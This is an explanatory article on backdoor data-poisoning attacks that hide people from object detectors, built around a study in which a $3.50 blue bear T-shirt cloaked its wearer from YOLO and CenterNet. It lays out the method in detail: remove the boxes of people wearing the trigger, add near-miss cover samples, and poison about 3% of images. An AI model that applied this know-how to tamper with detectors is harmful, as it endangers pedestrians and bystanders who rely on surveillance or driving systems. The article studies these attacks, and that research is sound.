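# Backdoor data-poisoning attacks that hide people from object detectors

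## What does it mean to hide a person from an object detector with a backdoor?

An object detector is a model that finds the objects in an image and marks each with a rectangle, a class such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence score. Surveillance systems, robots and self-driving cars use detectors to locate people. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. It appears only when a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, is present. A detector with a backdoor that hides people works normally except that it misses anyone who wears or carries the trigger.

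Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, filmed the effect in a crowded underground cafeteria. The detector drew boxes around the other people in the room, but not around a person in a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. The shirt was an ordinary one from an online shop and cost about $3.50. It hid its wearer because the researchers had tampered with the detector's training data.

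### From images to boxes

For each image, a detector returns a list of predictions. Each has a class, a bounding box (four numbers that define a rectangle) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector learns what a person looks like from labeled examples, not from hand-written rules. Annotators draw a box around every object of interest in thousands of images and name its class. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until the predictions come close to the annotations.

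The annotated boxes also determine what the detector learns to treat as background. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places reference boxes of nine shapes and sizes at each of roughly 2,400 positions in an image, more than 20,000 in all. A reference box that closely overlaps an annotated box becomes an example of an object. One that overlaps no annotated box by much becomes an example of background, and the cases in between have no effect. Because background would otherwise dominate training, each step uses a random sample of 256 reference boxes from an image, at least half of them background. Annotators don't mark the background itself, so the procedure treats a person they left out the same way as an empty stretch of floor.

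The same holds for the YOLO series, the other major family of detectors. The original design, *You Only Look Once* (2015), divides the image into a grid and sets the target confidence to zero for each cell that contains no object.

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies each region and refines its box. YOLO models are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass and usually run faster. This difference affects how easily poisoned data implants a backdoor.

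### When a person counts as found

A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the annotated one, so researchers need a measure of "close enough". They use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose an annotator has drawn a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high around a person, and the detector predicts a box of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. If the prediction is 50 pixels off, the overlap shrinks to 10,000, the union grows to 30,000, and the IoU is 0.33. Under the rule in *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a prediction matches an annotated object when its class is right and its IoU reaches a set threshold, commonly 0.5. At that threshold, the detector has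 found the person in the first case and missed them in the second, even though a viewer would still see a box on the person. Ma and colleagues use the same cutoff in the T-shirt experiments, counting the hiding as successful whenever the IoU is below 0.5.

Whoever runs the detector also chooses a confidence threshold and discards every prediction below it. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one misses real people. A person has therefore "disappeared" when no box that is both confident enough and well placed enough remains, though the model may still produce a low-confidence one.

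Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that both one-stage and two-stage detectors first produce a large set of candidate predictions. Many of these can sit on the same object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats the process on what is left. Some recent detectors skip this step, such as the YOLO26 models that Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, which learn to give one prediction per object directly.

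To hide a person, an attacker has to suppress every candidate box on them, because if only the best box is removed, the next best takes its place. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the T-shirt study, gives this as the main reason why hiding an object is harder than getting it mislabelled.

The standard score for a whole detector is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that receive a matching box. As the confidence cut-off falls, recall rises and precision tends to drop. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve for each class, and the area under it is that class's average precision. mAP is the mean over all classes. Backdoor studies mostly report mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The usual score on COCO, a large benchmark of everyday scenes, is much lower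 because it also averages over stricter thresholds. Stricter scoring and a harder dataset explain why YOLO26 scores between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO, while the far older YOLOv3 scores 86 on the VOC dataset in the T-shirt study.

### Where backdoors come from

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Its use to plant a backdoor in a neural network goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, which examined the risk to customers who pay someone else to train their models. The customer tests the finished network on held-out images, finds it accurate and accepts it. *BadNets* illustrates the attack with two networks side by side, one that does the advertised job and another that detects a trigger and overrides the answer when it appears. An attacker cannot deliver this pair because the customer has specified the architecture, but *BadNets*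 showed that poisoned training data can make a single ordinary network do both jobs.

With handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the corner of the image was enough to trigger the backdoor. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer almost every time the pixel was there. Gu and colleagues then moved to traffic signs, using Faster R-CNN, so an object detector was among the first backdoored models. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign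 networks that were active only when the trigger was present.

"BadNets" describes its backdoored networks' accuracy on clean signs as comparable to that of a network without a backdoor. The backdoored networks averaged 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for the normal one. But when the trigger was a bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Later attacks on detectors have mostly caused fewer such drops in clean accuracy.

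### Disappearance, misclassification and invented objects

In BadNets, the detector still drew boxes around the stop signs but assigned them the wrong class. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes four effects a trigger can have on a detector. It can change the class of the object next to it, or of every object in the image. It can produce a box where there is nothing, such as a phantom person on a motorway that makes a self-driving car brake. It can also make a real object's box vanish. This is called the disappearance attack, or cloaking when the object is a person.

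Hiding a person has quite different practical consequences from misclassifying one. A misclassified pedestrian still has a box at a known position, so software that uses the detector's output can react to it. After a successful disappearance attack, the output for that part of the image is the same as for empty ground. The attack also leaves the other detections in the image unchanged, so an operator could easily miss that one person in a crowd is undetected. Wang and colleagues discuss newer attacks in which one trigger corrupts detections across an entire image, which would be much harder to overlook.

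Researchers disagree somewhat about how different cloaking is from misclassification. The 2022 preprint presents them as different kinds of task. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) argues that cloaking is a special case of misclassification, because most detectors either have an explicit "background" class or treat a box with uniformly low class scores as background, so hiding an object amounts to misclassifying it as background. This seems right as an account of the training mathematics, and it explains why leaving out an annotation can work at all. But the preprint is still right that the two differ in practice. Studies of misclassification have often counted an attack as successful if one box had the wrong class, even when a second box with the correct class remained on the same object, whereas a cloaking attack fails if that second box remains.

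Dunnett and colleagues also distinguish targeted disappearance, which removes objects of one class, from untargeted disappearance, which removes any object with the trigger. The T-shirt attack is targeted at people.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial patch

People had found ways to hide from detectors before anyone tried it with a backdoor. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) kept the weights of a trained YOLOv2 detector fixed and used an optimisation algorithm to create an adversarial patch, a printable square whose pixels were adjusted until the detector's scores for people behind it collapsed. On test photographs with the patch added digitally, recall fell to 26%. Recall without any patch was 100% by construction, because the detector's own output on the clean photographs served as the reference. A patch of random noise reduced recall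 only to 87%, so most of the drop came from the optimised pattern rather than from obstruction. The patches did not carry over well to Faster R-CNN.

Hiding a person was harder when the patch was printed on cloth. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed the earlier patch on a T-shirt and measured an attack success rate of only 18%. They reached 57% with their own pattern by modelling how fabric wrinkles as the wearer moves. Because of figures like these, both versions of the T-shirt study describe patches as fragile in the real world and liable to look suspicious.

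That description is now out of date. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) optimises an entire outfit, shirt and trousers, that resembles ordinary camouflage. In physical tests, the outfit evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles. The attack also works to some extent on models it was not optimised for. In simulation, a pattern optimised against YOLOv8 succeeded in 76% of cases against YOLOv5 and 63% against YOLO26. It is still weaker at a distance, with success in simulation falling from 96% at 3 metres to 61% at 9 metres. Even so, the claim that adversarial clothing doesn't work is no longer a sound argument for the importance of backdoors.

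A backdoor gives the attacker more choice than a patch attack over which object hides a person. A patch attack changes only the input, so the attacker has to use whatever pattern the optimiser finds to exploit the existing model. A backdoor changes the model, so the attacker can pick almost anything as the trigger, including things already in circulation. Ma and colleagues give the example of a company uniform, which could cause a self-driving car with the backdoored detector to miss the company's staff, who didn't choose to hide and don't know that anything is wrong. Adversarial clothing could do this only if someone first got the staff to wear it.

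Backdoors may also remain a threat even if researchers learn to fix adversarial patterns. Gu and colleagues expected this because they regarded adversarial inputs as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor relies on recognising some feature of an input and treating it specially, which is what neural networks are designed to do.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the model before its training ends, by supplying data, training the model for the victim, or offering a pretrained model that the victim builds on. Someone making an adversarial patch doesn't have to interfere with the victim's training. They need only a finished detector to optimise against, either the victim's or a similar one.

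### What the attacker is trying to achieve

A cloaking backdoor should hide a person when the trigger is present and otherwise leave the detector as accurate as a clean one. The person is hidden if no "person" prediction both clears the confidence cut-off and matches that person's true box. A physical trigger has to work across camera angles, distances and lighting, which the attacker does not control.

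The victim accepts the model because its accuracy on test images is normal. The attacker usually has no access to those images but can count on them not to contain the trigger, and a well-made backdoor stays inactive without it. A good mAP is therefore weak evidence that a detector is free of backdoors.

A good mAP score on an ordinary test set is not good evidence that the attacker has fully met the first aim, which is for the detector to keep finding people who don't carry the trigger. In the T-shirt study, the trigger was the combination of the blue colour and the bear, so the detector should still find a person in a red shirt with the same bear. If the red shirt also activates the backdoor, the result is false cloaking, in which the backdoor hides a person without the trigger. Ordinary test sets contain hardly any red bear shirts, so this failure will barely change mAP, but anyone who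 owns such a shirt could expose the attack by wearing it past the camera.

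## How does an unlabelled person teach a detector to overlook a trigger?

In the T-shirt study, Ma and colleagues filmed volunteers in the blue bear shirt and in shirts of other colours, took still images from the videos, and drew a box around every person except the one in the blue shirt. They added 502 of these images to about 14,000 ordinary photographs, in which people kept their boxes. Training treats a person without a box as background, so the detector learns to overlook people wearing the blue shirt.

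### From a missing box to a background example

A formula called the loss measures how far the detector's predictions are from the annotations, and at each step of training an optimiser changes the weights slightly to lower it. The loss falls when the detector becomes more confident in "person" where a person has a box, or less confident where there is no box. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) point out in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* that using the standard loss therefore means assuming that annotators have boxed every object.

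Object detection datasets rarely have a box around every object. Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, put the share of objects without a box at 17% in COCO and 57% in the fourth version of Open Images, a much larger dataset. Missing boxes were a known problem well before the cloaking attacks, and the research on them shows how they affect a detector.

A missing label trains the detector against what it has already learned. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) describes this in YOLO. The network may locate an unlabelled object correctly and with high confidence, but the target confidence for that spot is still zero, so the update penalises a correct detection.

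Yang and colleagues observed this in Faster R-CNN. They recorded the model's detections on a training photograph just before and just after each time it trained on that photograph. Only a sofa had a box, and once the model learned to detect it, it kept doing so. The model also detected two monitors and a chair that had no boxes, but it stopped detecting them right after training on the photograph and detected them again by the next pass through the data. When the researchers deleted a random 10% of the boxes in the VOC dataset, detections of the unboxed objects as a group dipped in the same way. The share of these objects that the model detected still grew over the first five passes, apparently because it kept relearning them from similar objects that had boxes.

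Scattered omissions therefore do little lasting damage. The attacker's omissions have something in common that the detector can see.

### A toy example

A small calculation shows why that matters. It is an illustration, and real detectors are a good deal messier.

The usual loss for a yes-or-no question is cross-entropy. If the detector gives a region confidence p of being a person, the loss is −log p when the person has a box and −log(1 − p) when there is none. Suppose that all the people in the training data look alike to the detector, so that it has to give them all the same confidence, and that a share q of them have no box. The average loss per person is

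L(p) = −(1 − q) log p − q log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which means (1 − q)/p = q/(1 − p), and this gives

p = 1 − q

If 3% of the people lack a box, the best confidence for the detector to assign to a person is 0.97. It still finds everyone, including the people the annotators left out.

Adding up the pushes on the detector's raw score, the number it converts into a confidence, gives the same result. With cross-entropy, each example pushes the score by the difference between the confidence and the target. At a confidence of 0.97, each of 97 labelled people pushes the score up by 0.03, and each of 3 unlabelled people pushes it down by 0.97. Both total 2.91, so the score does not change.

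Now suppose that the 3 unlabelled people all wear a blue shirt with a bear on it, and that nobody else does. Everyone in the shirt is unlabelled and everyone else is labelled, so the best confidence is 0 for people in the shirt and 1 for the rest. With natural logarithms, the average loss falls from about 0.135 to zero, and this reduction drives the optimiser to use the shirt. The downward pushes on confidence now all act on one feature, and no labelled person has that feature, so no upward push offsets them.

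Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey the general version of this problem. They use the term propensity score, written e(x), for the probability that a positive example with appearance x receives a label. It follows from their definitions that a model which treats everything unlabelled as negative learns

P(label | x) = e(x) × P(person | x)

When labels are omitted at random, e(x), the probability that a person with appearance x is labelled, is the same for everyone, so all the confidences shrink by the same factor and keep their order. The cloaking attack sets e(x) to zero for people with the trigger and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. Labelling can also depend on a person's characteristics without an attack. Bekker and Davis give the example of illness, where wealth and the severity of symptoms affect who sees a doctor and therefore who has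 a diagnosis on record. Someone who knows how the labels were produced can correct for this bias, but the victim of a poisoning attack doesn't know that the missing labels depend on the trigger.

Unlike the toy example, some detectors train on only a sample of the background in each image, which weakens the false signal. Others use focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives extra weight to examples the detector gets badly wrong. Finding an unboxed person with high confidence counts as a bad error, and Wu and colleagues warn that focal loss would strengthen the false signal from such objects. The toy example also assumes that the detector recognises the shirt perfectly. How well it does so depends on how many examples it sees and how clearly they show the shirt.

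### Why the accuracy score hardly moves

The first half of the toy example, in which omissions are random, has good experimental support. Wu and colleagues removed 30% of the boxes from the VOC training data, and the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell only from 81.3 to 76.8. When they removed half the boxes, it was still 69.1.

Some of that drop came from having fewer labelled examples. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained a version that skipped the unboxed objects instead of counting them as background. It scored 79.3 with 30% of the boxes missing, so counting the objects as background lowered the score by about 2.5 points. The detector trained that way did not memorise the omissions, since it still reached an mAP of 84 on its own training photographs, where nearly a third of the objects had no box.

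The detector's confidence in real objects fell, as the toy example predicts. But average precision depends on whether real objects rank above false ones, and that order mostly stayed the same. The gap between the two detectors widened as Wu and colleagues raised the confidence threshold, so a user who sets a high threshold would miss more objects than you would expect from mAP.

A cloaking attack should disturb the score even less. It needs far fewer omissions, and the detector can put them down to the trigger instead of lowering its confidence in everyone. In the T-shirt study, average precision for the class "person" went from 89.2 to 88.7 with YOLOv3, from 89.8 to 89.9 with YOLOv4, and from 81.3 to 82.1 with CenterNet, another one-stage detector. Differences this small in both directions look like ordinary variation between training runs. (The study's poisoning rate of about 3% counts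 images, not people, so it isn't the q of the toy example.)

### When the trigger is hard to see

The rule from the toy example holds for any appearance. The best confidence is the share of similar-looking training examples that had a box. This gives a simple account of partial effects.

In poor light or at a distance, the trigger shirt may look like a bluish smudge, and so can plain blue clothes on labelled people. Suppose the detector's threshold is 0.5. If four in ten such smudges lacked a box in training, the best confidence is 0.6 and the detector reports the person. If six in ten lacked one, the best confidence is 0.4 and it misses the person. A small change in the view can therefore add or remove the wearer's box, which may flicker on and off in a video.

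When part of the trigger is hidden, the person wearing it may look like many people who had boxes in the training images. Ma and colleagues filmed three people walking away from the camera, so that the shirt's blue back was visible but the bear on the front was not. The backdoored detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames. Attackers can also raise the share of near-matches that have boxes by adding cover samples, which are correctly labelled images of people who almost match the trigger.

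### BadDet and the deleted boxes

*Dangerous Cloaking*, the preprint of the T-shirt study, appeared in January 2022. BadDet followed in May and measured the disappearance attack on standard datasets, using a digital trigger instead of a physical one.

In BadDet, Chan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images. They blended a small chessboard pattern into the image at each person and deleted every "person" box, but left the boxes for other objects in place. The poisoned images therefore contained no labelled people, whereas in the T-shirt study the other people in the scene kept their boxes.

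They tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. They counted an attack as successful when a person whom the detector would otherwise have found with a confidence above 0.5 no longer had a box above that threshold. The table also gives their results for a misclassification attack, in which the trigger made the detector label other objects as "person".

| Detector and dataset | People hidden | Average precision for "person", without and with trigger | Objects misclassified |
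|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.3% | 76.6 → 27.1 | 88.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 80.0% | 56.8 → 11.2 | 62.8% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 55.3% | 76.8 → 51.0 | 75.7% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 57.4% | 75.3 → 32.1 | 59.4% |

The chessboard hid fewer than 5% of people from detectors that Chan and colleagues had trained on clean data, so it did not work by covering people up. In the poisoned detectors, the average confidence for the vanished people was below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger. One would expect this low but nonzero confidence if the detector had learned to recognise the trigger well but not perfectly. Lowering the confidence threshold would not have helped much, because more than 80% of the vanished boxes had a confidence below 0.15.

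The attack was weaker on sheep, a rarer class, of which it hid 37%. Chan and colleagues concluded that disappearance needs many examples of the target class. They may be right, but the poisoning rate in this test was only 1%, which could also explain the weaker result. On VOC, the attack succeeded 67.8% of the time with the trigger at a random place inside the box, almost the same as with a fixed position. The backdoor also survived further training on clean data. After detectors poisoned on COCO were fine-tuned on clean VOC images, Faster R-CNN still missed 63% of people with the trigger, and YOLOv3 missed 51%.

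Oddly, Faster R-CNN was the easier of the two detectors to fool. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had described two-stage detectors as more robust to missing labels. In the T-shirt study, poisoned data alone mostly failed against Faster R-CNN, and Ma and colleagues attributed this to its random sampling of background regions. The much higher poisoning rate in BadDet is a plausible reason for the difference.

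### Hiding objects of any class

BadDet's version hides one chosen class. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, extended the attack to every class, so that the same trigger could hide a person, a stop sign or a bear. They poisoned 5% of the COCO training images by placing a small white patch on randomly chosen objects and setting the width and height of those objects' annotated boxes to zero. A box with no area has an IoU of zero with any real box, so this should have nearly the same effect as deleting the box, which makes the object's region background.

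The researchers measured success by how far mAP fell on test images in which every object had the patch. These figures use COCO's stricter average over several IoU thresholds:

| Detector | Clean images: normal model → poisoned model | Images with the patch: normal model → poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 → 36.9 | 35.2 → 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 → 39.0 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 → 41.1 | 39.2 → 13.5 |

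The patch alone lowered the normal models' mAP by 2 to 4 points, so the backdoor caused most of the collapse. It is less clear whether the detectors missed the objects, because false or duplicate boxes also lower mAP. Dunnett and colleagues later examined this weakness of the metric.

Three other patch designs worked about as well. After fine-tuning on clean images, the poisoned Faster R-CNN still had an mAP below 15 on patched images. In a small physical test, Luo and colleagues stuck a printed patch on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone and filmed them with an iPhone. Sparse R-CNN missed the objects in the few frames they showed.

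They also found that a higher poisoning rate strengthened the attack but lowered accuracy on clean images. The toy example has no such trade-off, because a detector that separates the trigger perfectly loses no accuracy on other objects. The trade-off in practice suggests that the detector partly learns to treat the objects themselves as background, not just the patch.

### Why hiding an object is harder than mislabelling it

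The toy example gives each person a single confidence, but in a real detector the trigger has to suppress every candidate box on the person. Suppose 20 candidate boxes would each be good enough to count as a detection, and the trigger suppresses each with a probability of 95%. If the suppressions were independent, all 20 boxes would disappear only 36% of the time (0.95^20). The true figure would be higher, because overlapping boxes cover much the same pixels and so tend to be suppressed together.

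Dunnett and colleagues add a second reason. In a misclassification attack, the tampered object is still labelled as an object, so it provides a strong training signal. In a disappearance attack, it is treated as background. Detectors make a vast number of background predictions, nearly all about real background, so the few that concern the trigger contribute a tiny part of the total training signal.

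BadDet's results only partly support this. On VOC, misclassification succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than disappearance with both detectors. On COCO, the two success rates were almost equal with YOLOv3, and disappearance succeeded more often with Faster R-CNN (80% against 63%). But the comparison isn't fair, because the misclassification attack had a higher poisoning rate (30% instead of 20%) and had to work on objects of every class except "person". Chan and colleagues attribute its weak COCO results to the many small objects in that dataset.

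The way a detector matches predictions to objects during training may matter too. Dunnett and colleagues distinguish detectors that match each object to one prediction from those that allow several. In their tests on traffic signs, with the trigger in fixed positions, deleting boxes hid 94% of the signs from DINO, a transformer-based detector that uses one-to-one matching, but only 4% from Faster R-CNN, which allows several matches. We would expect this gap if overlapping predictions were the main obstacle. But matching can't be the whole explanation, because deleting boxes hid 65% of the signs from YOLOv5, which Dunnett and colleagues group with DINO, and 59% from FCOS, which they group with Faster R-CNN.

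## What do cover samples do?

Cover samples are correctly labelled training images that teach a model when the backdoor should stay inactive. Attackers use them to try to prevent false cloaking and similar misfires, since a backdoor can fail by activating too often as well as by not activating.

In image classification, a cover sample usually shows the real trigger on an object that the attacker wants the network to classify correctly. In the T-shirt study, the covers instead show people in shirts that only resemble the trigger, which are black or yellow versions of the bear shirt. These people are labeled with bounding boxes as usual.

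### Covers that show the real trigger

The idea goes back at least to Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), who attacked a traffic-sign classifier in *Demon in the Variant*. They first tried the attack without covers, putting a small trigger pattern on 200 pictures of one type of sign and labelling them as another type. The trained network then gave the wrong label to 55% of all signs with the pattern, although only one type had carried it in training. It did the same with nearly all random pictures that had the pattern but no sign in them. The network had mostly learned to react to the pattern and ignore what was underneath.

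That is no use to an attacker who wants a narrower effect. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that mistakes a crooked system administrator for the chief executive, but still recognises anyone else who happens to wear the trigger. To get this kind of backdoor, they added pictures of other signs with the pattern and the correct label. Mislabelled pictures made up 2% of the training data throughout:

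| Covers, as a share of training data | Chosen sign misclassified | Other signs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.5% | 96.3% | 5.7% |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

Without covers, the pattern affected roughly 60% of all signs, counting the chosen type, at similar poisoning rates. So about 40 cover images were enough to prevent most of the effect on other signs, and going beyond 0.6% of the data made no real difference. The attack on the chosen sign stayed as effective because the network could fit all the labels by learning to respond to the pattern only on that type of sign.

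In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) put a trigger on images of every class and picked at random which of them to label correctly, so the network had no rule to learn for when the trigger should change the label. They did this to hide the backdoor. Some defences look for the unusually strong reaction that a trigger normally causes inside a network, and contradictory examples weaken that reaction.

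Covers make the attack less successful. With 150 mislabelled images, the attack success rate was 89% without covers, 76.5% with 150 covers and 56.5% with 450. These figures depended on using a stronger trigger in testing than in training. When Qi and colleagues used the same trigger for both, with equal numbers of covers and mislabelled images, the attack worked 52% of the time. That is about what you would expect if half the training images with the trigger are labelled correctly, half are mislabelled, and nothing else distinguishes them.

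### Covers that show a near miss

A visible feature separates the covers in the T-shirt study from the trigger, so they don't conflict with the attack. Extending the toy example from the previous section shows what the covers add.

Suppose that 50 people in the training photographs wear the blue bear shirt and have no box, and that nobody else wears a bear. The logo alone then predicts perfectly who lacks a box, and so does the combination of logo and colour. Nothing in the photographs favours the combination, so the detector may learn to rely on the logo alone, in which case it would also miss people in red bear shirts.

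Now add 50 people in black or yellow bear shirts, all with boxes. Suppose also that 200 people wear something blue, including the 50 in the trigger shirt. The best the detector can do depends on which feature it uses:

| Feature the detector relies on | People with the feature who have a box | Best confidence for them | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear logo | 50 of 100 | 0.5 | 69 |
| Blue clothing | 150 of 200 | 0.75 | 112 |
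| Both together | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

Training favours the combination because it is the only one of the three that fits every label. The attacker has to supply the black and yellow shirts, but probably not the people in plain blue clothes, because some of the 14,000 ordinary photographs presumably show such people already. These people are labelled with boxes, so they act as unplanned covers.

None of the covers teach the detector that the print has to be a bear. A blue shirt with any print on the chest would therefore also be a perfect predictor, unless the ordinary photographs happen to contain enough blue shirts with other prints.

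### Which shirts hid their wearers?

Ma and colleagues left the red and grey versions of the bear shirt out of the training data. They then photographed five students, each in a different colour of the shirt, and had them swap so that each wore the blue one in turn. CenterNet missed whoever was in blue and found the other four, including those in red and grey. The swaps also showed that the backdoor didn't depend on who wore the shirt. In another picture, the detector missed a student who wore the blue shirt back to front with the bear still in view.

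The evidence on colour is encouraging for the attacker but limited. It consists of a few still images, with no false cloaking rate for red or grey. The red shirt also appears in several of the study's longer videos, where Ma and colleagues report that the detectors found everyone except the person in blue.

They tested a blue shirt without the bear logo in the video of people walking away from the camera down a car-park ramp, and the detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames. (The preprint by Ma and colleagues had given this as 0%.) This is a good result, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor in an image network, as *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) notes when comparing image networks with language models. But a person seen from behind differs from the training examples in more than the missing logo, so a plain blue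 shirt seen from the front would have been a cleaner test.

For a harder test in their 2025 paper, Ma and colleagues bought three other blue shirts with different patterns and filmed a short video of each. The detector missed the wearers in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames.

The 14.5% is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't give the length of the clips, but 0.42% would be one missed frame in about 240, which is four seconds of video at the study's usual 60 frames per second. If the second clip was about as long, the detector missed the wearer for a little over half a second in total. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so one awkward pose could account for many of the misses. The paper also doesn't compare these results with an unpoisoned detector's on the same clips. Ordinary detectors miss people too, so some of the 14.5%, and perhaps all five frames from the car park, may have nothing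 to do with the backdoor.

### Would more covers have helped?

Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to the lack of covers with other patterns. The training data included bear shirts in other colours, and they argue that these taught the detector to find people in non-blue shirts. They expect that adding covers with other patterns would mostly fix the problem.

This fits the toy example and is probably at least part of the answer. But it can't be the whole explanation, because all three patterns lacked cover samples and only the second caused much false cloaking. That pattern may look more like the bear, or the lighting in that clip may have been worse.

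Ma and colleagues also didn't train a detector with pattern covers or one without the colour covers, so we don't know how much the black and yellow shirts contributed. Even without them, red and grey shirts might not have triggered the backdoor, because blue is a large and obvious part of the trigger.

Better evidence comes from face recognition. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors that made a network identify anyone wearing a certain accessory as a particular person. They tested the networks on 26 other common accessories, such as scarves, masks and headbands. When the trigger was a bandana, more than half of these accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time. After the researchers added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas to the training data and retrained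 the networks, accidental activations fell sharply, though not to zero.

Other objects activated the backdoor far less often when the trigger was sunglasses. The 26 accessories did so only 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. Wenger and colleagues traced this to three of the ten people in the clean training data, who wore ordinary glasses and so served as accidental covers. When they removed these three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

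This experiment is close to the one missing from the T-shirt study, and the effect was very large. It isn't a perfect substitute, because removing three people also left the network with seven identities to tell apart instead of ten, and recognising a face is a different task from finding a person. Still, the result makes it quite likely that the colour covers mattered, and that pattern covers would have reduced the 14.5% if the backdoor caused it.

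Backdoors in text classifiers have the same problem. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema as the trigger in a classifier of film reviews. Part of the sentence, "I have watched this movie with my friends", activated the backdoor 94% of the time, almost as often as the whole sentence. Their own attack used several words together as the trigger and included cover samples, which were correctly labelled texts containing only some of those words. The average rate at which partial triggers activated the backdoor fell from 64% to 8%, while the success rate of the full trigger stayed at 96%. They also changed the training method, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cover samples alone.

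Near-miss covers could also weaken a cloaking attack in poor light, when a blue bear shirt looks much like a black one, because the covers train the detector to draw boxes around people in black bear shirts. The T-shirt study can't show whether this happened, again because every poisoned detector was trained with the same colour covers.

### What false cloaking means for bystanders

If the detector belongs to a self-driving car or a machine that stops when people come near, false cloaking endangers people who happen to be wearing a shirt similar to the trigger. The risk depends on how the misses are spread over time. Many systems track people from frame to frame and can bridge a gap of a few frames, but a miss that lasts a second or two could be very dangerous at driving speed.

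False cloaking is also a problem for the attacker. Wenger and colleagues point out that accidental activations could make a model's owner suspicious, possibly even before the model is in use. An investigator can discover that something is wrong without finding the exact trigger, as long as they find something similar that reliably hides its wearer. A single miss proves little because detectors overlook people for many ordinary reasons, but it is much harder to explain why a detector misses the same person whenever they wear one shirt and finds them in every other.

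Combining features lowers the chance of such accidents. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this in language models with backdoors triggered by certain words. One-word triggers activated the backdoor in 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries, and two-word combinations did so in at most 0.3%. These rates are averages over everyday inputs, like a detector's mAP, so they are weak evidence of what happens when an input, or a person's shirt, nearly matches the trigger.

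An attacker can't prepare cover samples for everything that resembles the trigger. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) calls false positives inevitable for any backdoor in open-world use. With clothing, for example, covers can include a few colours and prints, but shops sell thousands. A rarer trigger would have fewer lookalikes but would draw more attention, and much of the appeal of a $3.50 T-shirt is that it is inconspicuous.

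## How well did the trigger T-shirt work on real video?

In the videos that Ma and colleagues filmed, the blue bear shirt hid its wearer from one-stage detectors in nearly every frame. Over 16 of the videos, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, averaged 97.9% with YOLOv3, 98.6% with YOLOv4 and 99.0% with CenterNet. That is a strong result for an attack that used a shop-bought shirt and a few hundred tampered images. But the 16 videos last only about three minutes in total and all feature the same shirt, so they are good evidence that the attack can work but much weaker evidence of how often it would.

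### Training data and accuracy

The detectors were trained on 14,041 clean photographs from VOC, a public dataset with 20 classes of everyday objects, and 502 poisoned images, which made up about 3.5% of the total (the paper rounds this to 3%). The poisoned images show three volunteers, but the paper doesn't report how many include the blue shirt, so we don't know how many people in the training data had no box.

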